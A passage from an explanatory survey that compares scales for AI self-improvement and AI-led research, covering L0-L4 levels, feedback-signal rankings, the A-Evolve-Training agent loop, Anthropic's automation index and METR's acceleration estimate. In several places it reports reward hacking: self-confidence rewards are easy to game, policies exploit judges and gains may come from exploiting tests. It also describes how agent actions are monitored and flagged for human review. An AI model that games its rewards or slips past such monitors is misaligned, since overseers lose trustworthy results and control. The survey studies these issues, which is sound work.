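| The policy, in a training phase | A model trains on answers that it judged itself | 340 |
| The evaluator | A rubric gains new criteria | 318 |
| The research process | An agent designs and runs experiments | 139 |

The other 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

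The second axis, *loop closure*, describes who validates the improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, software generates the signal, while people audit the results and decide whether to deploy. A closed loop has no human review. Keeta's CARE is human-on-the-loop, but would be closed if nobody audited or approved its new versions.

Nearly all the papers fall in the human-on-the-loop row. Chen, Wang and Qu reserve the term "open-ended recursive self-improvement" for systems that also change their own criteria or machinery of improvement and have no fixed outside standard. The counts are approximate because keyword rules and a single annotator classified the papers, and AI companies publish only part of their work.

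A loop can count as fully closed on the grid even though people did most of the work, as in the unattended weekend run on *DAPO*'s stored answers. An L4 system whose releases need approval is only human-on-the-loop. It would also occupy several cells because its policy and evaluator both improve, and the grid cannot show that each depends on the other.

### From formal proof to self-assessment

Two closed loops can differ greatly in reliability, so Chen, Wang and Qu also rank the signals from which a loop can learn. The last column adds the level of each signal on the L0 to L4 scale:

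| Rank | Signal | Main weakness | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers | They cover few tasks | L2 |
| 2 | Execution feedback, such as software tests | A wrong program can pass | L2 |
| 3 | Reward models and language-model judges | The judge's competence limits them, and a policy can exploit them | L1 |
| 4 | The model's own confidence or agreement | They are the easiest to game | L2 |

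Replacing a reward model with a confidence reward raises a training loop's level but lowers its rank. Confidence rewards and proof checking are both in L2 because neither relies on human judgement, but proof checking is at the top of the ranking and confidence is at the bottom. The ranking is more useful for predicting whether training will go wrong. A theorem-proving loop can run indefinitely without accepting a false proof, though there is still a risk that a theorem was mistranslated.

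According to the abstract, the strength of demonstrated self-improvement "tracks" this ranking. Chen, Wang and Qu describe this as a qualitative pattern in the papers they surveyed, not a measured law. Their examples from the top two ranks include FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which search for better algorithms by running and scoring candidate programs. Improvement is also easiest to demonstrate on problems like these. A system that writes better essays might have improved just as much, but no one could prove it, so the pattern may partly reflect what researchers can measure.

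A fairer test would keep the model and tasks the same and change only the signal. The knight-and-knave experiments by Qi, Baby and colleagues came close to this. In them, a small model gained less from its own verdicts than from true labels. That result supports the bottom of the ranking but provides little evidence about the order of the upper ranks.

Chen, Wang and Qu also cite the Mirror Loop study, in which models from three providers criticized their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55 per cent over the rounds, and one verification step in the third round restored it. This evidence applies only to the lowest rank, and it concerns self-critique rather than training. The drop could also mean that some answers needed no more changes.

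A strong signal doesn't guarantee stable training either. In another study they cite, a policy learning to code from a truly verifiable reward improved and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero. Two kinds of penalty for moving too far from earlier versions did not prevent the collapse.

### Where the training data come from

Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, divide the loop into five parts: acquiring data, selecting it, updating the model, refining answers during use, and evaluating the whole process. (The first author is Haoyan Yang, not the Zhiqin Yang of the L0 to L4 scale.) For each part, they describe how a model could do work that developers now do. They also order the ways of acquiring data by how little the model depends on existing sources:

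1. In *static curation*, the model chooses from material that already exists, such as web pages.
2. In *environment interaction*, it acts through tools or simulators and learns from the responses.
3. In *synthetic generation*, it produces new data from what it already knows.

This division covers work that the L0 to L4 scale largely leaves out. In Craw4LLM, for instance, people wrote the web pages, but a scoring model decides which ones to collect for the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Craw4LLM visited 21 per cent of the pages and kept over 95 per cent of the performance of an ideal selection.

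Yang, Xerri and colleagues require that the loop run without ongoing human annotation or correction, and that each round build on earlier ones. They allow teacher models, judges and other outside components. A small model that learned everything from another company's stronger model could therefore qualify as self-improving. Its developers would need no annotators but would depend on the other company and, indirectly, on the people who helped train its model.

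Their order of data sources is also a poor guide to quality. R-Zero takes its answers from a majority vote, so it counts as synthetic generation. Absolute Zero also depends on an environment because it gets its answers from Python. R-Zero therefore ranks higher for independence from outside sources, although its answers are less reliable.

### What limits each stage

Some loops have plenty of tasks but unreliable scores. Others have accurate scores but can afford few attempts. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, compares such limits for agents that handle images, sound or physical movement as well as text. He splits each cycle into three stages, with two factors that can hold back each one:

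| Stage | Limiting factors |
|---|---|
| Generating experience | The number of attempts, and how much each one teaches |
| Getting feedback | Its accuracy, and whether it identifies the action responsible |
| Updating the agent | How much the agent retains, and whether this helps on other tasks |

Two of these factors, the number of affordable attempts and the attainable accuracy of feedback, form a grid for types of task:

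| | Many attempts | Few attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate feedback available | Reasoning about images | Using apps and websites |
| Accurate feedback unavailable | Generating images | Handling objects with a robot |

Simulation can give a robot both more attempts and better feedback.

The grid helps explain why a method that works in one field may fail in another. Majority voting works when several attempts can give the same answer. But two robot arms can pick up a cup along different paths, so comparing the paths wouldn't show which attempt succeeded. A learned simulator saves a robot from slow physical trials but offers little to a reasoning model that can already make many attempts quickly. Jiang infers these judgements from studies of single fields and says that nobody has tested them. Someone could refute a prediction that a method won't help in another field by applying it there unchanged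 and showing that it beats a version with the same resources but no self-improvement.

The limits describe types of task, so a particular system may do worse than its position suggests. For example, accurate feedback is possible for apps and websites, but ZeroGUI relies on a model to read screenshots.

Jiang also sets a minimum for calling a loop self-evolving. The loop must run without human intervention after it starts, learn from attempts by the current policy, keep its updates after each episode, and repeat. The agent must also choose its goals, produce its feedback or write its updates. A loop that meets only the first four conditions is a "fixed loop", which serves as a control for measuring what self-improvement adds. *DAPO* training on its stored problems would be a fixed loop. The L0 to L4 scale has no such minimum, since even L0 counts as a level.

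### Who decides how to improve

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere, proposes a single scale from Level 1 to Level 5. The researchers uploaded it on 10 September 2026, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The scale concerns who makes the decisions about improvement. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the stages as follows:

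- At the first, the AI carries out improvement procedures that engineers designed.
- It then begins to choose how to upgrade itself.
- In later stages, it works out what information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after deployment.
- At the last, it keeps refining the methods used to improve AI.

Improvements must outlast a single task and pass to successor systems. CNA does not separate the third stage from the fourth.

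This scale counts changes to the method of learning, which the L0 to L4 scale leaves out. If an AI kept inventing better update rules while people still wrote every practice problem and its answer, it could approach Level 5 on this scale, but its training would remain at L0 on the other.

The top level needs a clear line between ordinary learning and a change to the learning method. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), which proposes a different scale for robots, draws this line by whether a component helps carry out tasks or is used only during improvement. A robot's controller belongs to the first group and Eureka's reward code to the second. Running the existing procedure to improve the controller is an ordinary update. A change to the procedure itself, such as a new objective or selection criterion, is a *meta-level update* if it remains in force for later improvement.

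A meta-level update may still be useless. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives its top grade only to a revised improver that produces larger gains than the original when both start with the same learners and matched resources. For example, each version could get 100 hours of computing time to train copies of the same model, and the trained copies could then be compared on independent tests. The paper's grades also run from L0 to L3, but they measure evidence, so a claim of "L3" is ambiguous unless the developer names the scale.

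Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He said evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have improved systems through feedback for decades. He considers it harder to get AI to do the research for more powerful successors without relying on human expertise and physical infrastructure. He argued that recursive self-improvement also requires a system to improve its training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world.

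His historical point is a good reason to separate ordinary learning from changes to the training method, since AlphaZero improved enormously under an update rule that its developers fixed. His hardware condition is stricter than Level 5 as CNA describes it, because a system could improve training methods on the chips it already has, though hardware could still determine how far such improvement goes. The preprint acknowledges that computing costs might outweigh the benefits, and that people may have to check whether gains are real or come from exploiting tests.

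Kayla Blomquist, who researches AI at Oxford and co-founded the Oxford China Policy Lab, told Live Science that the paper offers no practical road map but could help developers and policymakers understand the technical challenges and safety risks. She also doubted that there would be an obvious "last" model built by humans, because the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility. By the same reasoning, a system may spend a long time between levels if engineers hand over the choice of training data in one year and the choice of update rule in another.

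### A-Evolve-Training

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) handed a substantial part of this work to agents, which spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron language model for NVIDIA's public competition. The competition used logic puzzles in which a model must identify and apply hidden rules, for example to change strings of bits or solve equations.

People first built and checked a workspace with the base model, the data pipeline and the code for training and evaluation. The system then ran four rounds:

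1. Eight identical agents received copies of the workspace. One ran the original recipe to measure noise, and each of the others explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data.
2. The agents edited the code and data, started training runs, fixed failures and evaluated the resulting models.
3. A collector agent combined their results with scores from the competition's public leaderboard.
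4. A meta agent used this report to rewrite the search policy, which told the next eight agents what to explore. It had to follow a "constitution" that it could not change.

The workspace never changed, so recipes from different rounds remained comparable. Shi, He and colleagues had abandoned an earlier design, in which specialized agents passed unfinished work to each other, because random variation accumulated along with the intended changes and made it hard to tell what had helped.

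The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000 on 1 June 2026. Nobody intervened between the completion of the workspace and the final submission. The team also ran the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but these runs had no human comparison, so they show only that the system works at those sizes.

In the later rounds, the agents found changes that raised the internal test score to between 0.93 and 0.94. Accuracy on equations rose to 0.82 after a long period near 0.65. But the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The meta agent then told the next agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score.

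Shi, He and colleagues present this reversal as discovery rather than mere optimization. The system did notice that its internal test had become misleading, but people had already told it to trust the external leaderboard if the two scores disagreed. Its constitution said that the leaderboard was authoritative and that any gap between the scores was a signal for calibration.

The 0.86 is also weaker evidence than a score on a test the loop had never used. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), which examines the evidence for self-improvement claims, records whether a study's headline score uses the same signal that selected the changes. Here the collector checked the leaderboard every round, so the score is not independent, although four rounds leave limited room for overfitting. The paper also counts how often researchers reran the whole loop. The four rounds here count as one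 run.

Choosing a training recipe fits the second stage of *The Last AI Built by Humans*. Rewriting the search policy goes further, because it changes how the system selects later improvements. It is unclear whether the new policy was better at finding them. The score rose over the rounds, but later agents also inherited better settings, so a fair test would start the old and new policies from the same point. The loop was also not fully recursive, because only the search policy and a log of findings passed from one round to the next, so the improved Nemotron model never took over the agents' work.

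### Absolute Zero on all the gradings

Absolute Zero, in which one model writes and solves programming exercises that Python checks, is classified differently under each grading scheme. Chen, Wang and Qu themselves list it under self-play in training. The L0 to L4 entry is based on how Yang, Fu and colleagues classify similar loops, and the other entries apply the published descriptions to it.

| Grading | Place of Absolute Zero | Reason |
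|---|---|---|
| L0 to L4 | L3, as a boundary case | The model writes exercises, but the interpreter is fixed |
| Target and loop closure | Policy training, human-on-the-loop | Python supplies the signal, and people evaluate the trained model |
| Ranking of signals | Second of four | The reward comes from running code |
| Source of data | Between interaction and synthetic generation | The model writes programs, and Python computes their outputs |
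| Limits on multimodal agents | Outside the survey | The model handles only text |
| *The Last AI Built by Humans* | Level 1, with one feature of a later stage | People designed the procedure, but the model chooses its exercises |

The largest disagreement is between L3 and Level 1. Yang, Fu and colleagues give credit for generating experience, whereas the newer scale starts with who decides how the system improves. People chose Absolute Zero's three exercise types, its reward formulas and its update rule, but the model can decide what to practise next, which CNA lists among the later stages. Absolute Zero therefore has part of a later stage without the second stage, so these levels do not form a strict sequence either.

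By the test in *Who Improves the Robot?*, training the proposer is an ordinary update under fixed rules, not a meta-level update, even though it changes the exercises. The same parameters also solve the exercises, so they belong to the part that carries out tasks.

The middle rating for loop closure depends on what counts as an improvement. Nobody reviews the thousands of parameter updates made during training, so the loop is closed if each update counts. If the improvement is the finished model, the loop isn't closed, because people still test the model and decide whether to use it.

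Its second-place rank among signals is an average across exercises whose feedback varies in reliability. Python's feedback is practically certain when the solver has to predict a program's output, but the hidden examples may not reveal every mistake when it has to write a program from examples.

Jiang's survey excludes Absolute Zero only because of its type of input. Absolute Zero still meets his conditions for a self-evolving loop, because the model chooses its own tasks and learns from its current attempts. Attempts take little compute and Python's feedback is accurate, so the most likely limit is how much the model learns from each new exercise. None of the other gradings in the table would point a developer to that problem.

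## Scales for AI research work and for agents in use

AI companies also use "autonomy in self-improvement" to mean the share of their research work that AI does. Besides rewards and tasks, building a model requires deciding which ideas to try, writing the code, keeping the chips running and working out why a training run failed. An AI can take over much of this work without changing what people must supply during training.

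### Six ratings for a piece of research work

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a way to measure that share. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is a database that divides about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. O\*NET's tasks for computer researchers are too general to show what AI has automated, so Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks at a frontier AI company. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch AI then rated how far it thought current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5.

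Anthropic uses the same scale and calls its levels AL0 to AL5. The table's last column gives invented examples for one kind of work on the list, monitoring a training run.

| Level | What AI does | When a training run goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer finds and repairs the fault alone |
| AL1, marginal | Helps now and then with lookups, ideas or wording, without changing how people work | The engineer asks what an error message means |
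| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person does most of it and reviews everything | AI plots the measurements that the engineer requests |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large parts under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the parts together | AI tests three explanations, and the engineer chooses a repair |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to get the run working, AI finds the fault and prepares a repair for approval |
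| AL5, autonomous | Completes the task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the fault, repairs it and restarts the run |

Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. The line between AL3 and AL4 is especially hard to draw, because two raters may disagree about what counts as close direction. Descriptions of the top level, AL5, also differ. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's version, in which an AI would identify the problem, decide what work it requires, and develop, test and deploy the solution. Epoch AI's wording is less strict, since an AI could qualify by completing a task alone after a person had chosen it.

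### From under 1 to 26 per cent

Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. To compile it, the company examined internal records of work, including Slack messages and other documents, and used its own models to rate the work. By August, Claude was leading 26 per cent of it, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, so AI collaborated on roughly two-thirds without leading. None was at AL5. (CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story, gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March, which would make the rise slightly faster.)

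Claude helps produce the ratings, which is an obvious weakness. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A steady bias in Claude's favour would inflate every month's figure, so it could hardly produce the whole rise, but it could still make the 26 per cent figure too high. Anthropic could test for this by having people rate a random sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

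Written records may also miss some of what people do, because two researchers can make a decision over lunch without writing it down. Claude's share of the work also depends on the unit used to measure it. Suppose Claude leads 99 bug fixes in a month and a researcher makes one decision about which model to train next. Claude's share is 99 per cent if each piece of work counts equally, but much lower if work is measured by time and the decision took a week of meetings. The share can also rise without people giving anything up, if Claude does extra work that nobody had time for before.

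The index is still more informative than the amount of code an AI writes, because an engineer can have the AI write every line and still decide what to build. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool put the AI-written share of the company's code at "pretty much 100%". HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* gives Anthropic's later figure for May as over 80 per cent of the code merged into its codebase. By either figure, Claude was writing most of the code months before it led a third of the research work.

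AL4 requires human supervision, but the rating does not measure how close that supervision is. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before it takes effect, and that month it blocked about 21,000 out of a billion decisions. A second system reviews records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review, and people see about 50 of those.

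### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI measures its progress against two dated milestones. In autumn 2025, according to The Information, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI with the research ability of an intern by September 2026 and one capable of more advanced research by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first milestone on time. It defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

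The evidence OpenAI published is mostly about how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The ratio measures agent activity rather than useful research, because an eight-hour experiment counts the same whether it fails or succeeds.

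OpenAI's data on results are less impressive. Its agents became more successful between January and July at tasks of several lengths, but over half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. That is compatible with an intern who works under direction, and also with AL4, which allows a person to correct the work along the way. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's categories, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction.

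OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision to advance both deep learning and *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. The goal is worded loosely enough that people could easily disagree in 2028 about whether a system meets it.

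### High on one scale, low on the other

Suppose a company asks an AI to build everything for a round of RLHF. The AI writes the page where people compare answers, the code that fits the reward model and the code that updates the policy. It starts the run, fixes a fault overnight and writes the report. Most of this work would rate AL4 or AL5. But the supervision stays at L0 and L1, because 40 people still spend a month comparing answers.

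A graduate student without a coding assistant could build a small version of Absolute Zero, in which a model writes its own exercises. She would type the code, start each round by hand, copy the new exercises between folders and draw the graphs herself. Her research work would be at AL0, but the training would still be a boundary case of L3, like Absolute Zero. PAIRED is a real example. Its adversary designed new environments in 2020, before researchers had AI agents that could run their experiments.

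The two measures are separate but overlap in places. Epoch AI's list includes building datasets and running evaluations. If a company lets its model write the training exercises that its staff used to write, a rater could count this as research work that AI now leads, and the same change could move the training from L2 to L3. A rater who counts this way would also give the student's model some credit for its exercises. A company that reports both measures should therefore say whether it counted the same work twice.

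### Scales for scientists and for users

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (August 2026) grades scientific autonomy in six levels. Such a scale applies to any science, so an AI that planned and ran chemistry experiments could rate highly without improving any AI model. OpenAI's automated researcher would have to rate highly in AI research specifically.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An *operator* directs the agent and calls on it for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with it. A *consultant* gives advice and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* decides only on risky or difficult steps, and an *observer* watches and can stop the agent. The paper treats the level as a design choice, separate from the agent's capabilities. A developer may therefore require approval for every payment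 even though the agent could make them all without help.

Because of this separation, a rise from AL3 to AL4 in Anthropic's index may mean that Claude has become better at research, or that managers have stopped asking for close direction. The records show how the work is arranged, but other tests are needed to determine whether Claude's ability justifies that arrangement.

The *Digital Apprentice* (June 2026) adds conditions for moving between levels and requires a person to authorize each move up. For example, an agent might have to complete 200 supervised training runs without a serious fault before a person could authorize it to start runs alone. On the L0 to L4 scale, by contrast, a method changes level as soon as its reward or experience comes from a different source, even if nobody has decided that the change is wise.

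Each scale is useful for a different forecast:

| Scale | What it can contribute to a forecast |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index | How quickly people are handing research work to AI |
| OpenAI's milestones | A dated prediction that can turn out wrong |
| Scientific autonomy | Whether an AI could do research in other fields |
| User roles | How much human attention each agent will require |
| Digital Apprentice | When an agent could qualify for more autonomy, if people grant it |
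| L0 to L4 | Whether training will keep needing new answers, judgements and tasks from people |

Epoch AI hoped that better ratings would eventually give forecasters a trend to extend, and some have already begun. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

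Very different curves fit the figures at the start and end of the index's first six months. The following projections assume that the February figure was exactly 1 per cent. If the share keeps rising by about 4 points a month, Claude will lead 90 per cent of the work in late 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and levels off near 100 per cent, it will reach that level in early 2027. If it keeps multiplying at the same rate, it would pass 90 per cent in autumn 2026. Even a share of 100 per cent at AL4 would leave a person supervising and approving every task. Epoch AI also warns that future systems may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research, in which case a list of human tasks would miss much of what matters.

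*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests tracking how researchers divide their time and how research spending is split between labour and capital. These figures would show whether people are moving to other work, without relying on a model's rating of who led a task.

### Evidence that research has sped up

A company can automate a quarter of its research without getting results any sooner if the remaining work limits the speed of the research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models and assesses their risks, examined Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews with key staff.

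METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main published measurement comes from an index that Anthropic builds from benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times, an index that used to gain 10 points a year would now gain 19.

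Since the interval includes values below 2, the benchmark scores do not show that the pace has at least doubled, and they do not flatly contradict Anthropic's September finding. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, gave a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes later models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz observes that one could still argue from the released models alone that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration overall.

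METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current acceleration in progress. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a great deal of uncertainty. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would have raised that to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. The claim that AI has doubled the speed of research at Anthropic is therefore somewhat stronger than METR's central estimates support.

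Nearly all of this has happened below AL5. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's view that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Forecasters who expect faster progress only after full autonomy will therefore expect it too late. In May, METR (2026) had similarly objected that the argument in Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

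Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort. It had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

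Even if individuals really did work 12 times as fast, the company could speed up by only a factor of 2. Suppose half of a project's time is waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes everything else 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of its former time, which is a speed-up of about 1.85.

Anthropic and Redwood Research disagree about how much faster people must work to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed with Mythos, or about 40 times. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research argues that a gain of 40 times would do far more than double progress, and guesses that about 5 times would be enough. METR's twofold estimate and the staff's figure of 12 suggest an answer well below 40, but the poll is too unreliable to settle the question.

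OpenAI has published nothing comparable to METR's ratio. Its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but its computing power had also grown considerably. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such counts, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck.

METR's measurement may be off in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But further automation could speed up progress beyond the current estimate. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it is not confident in this conclusion.

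Outsiders can hardly check any of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and on 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.
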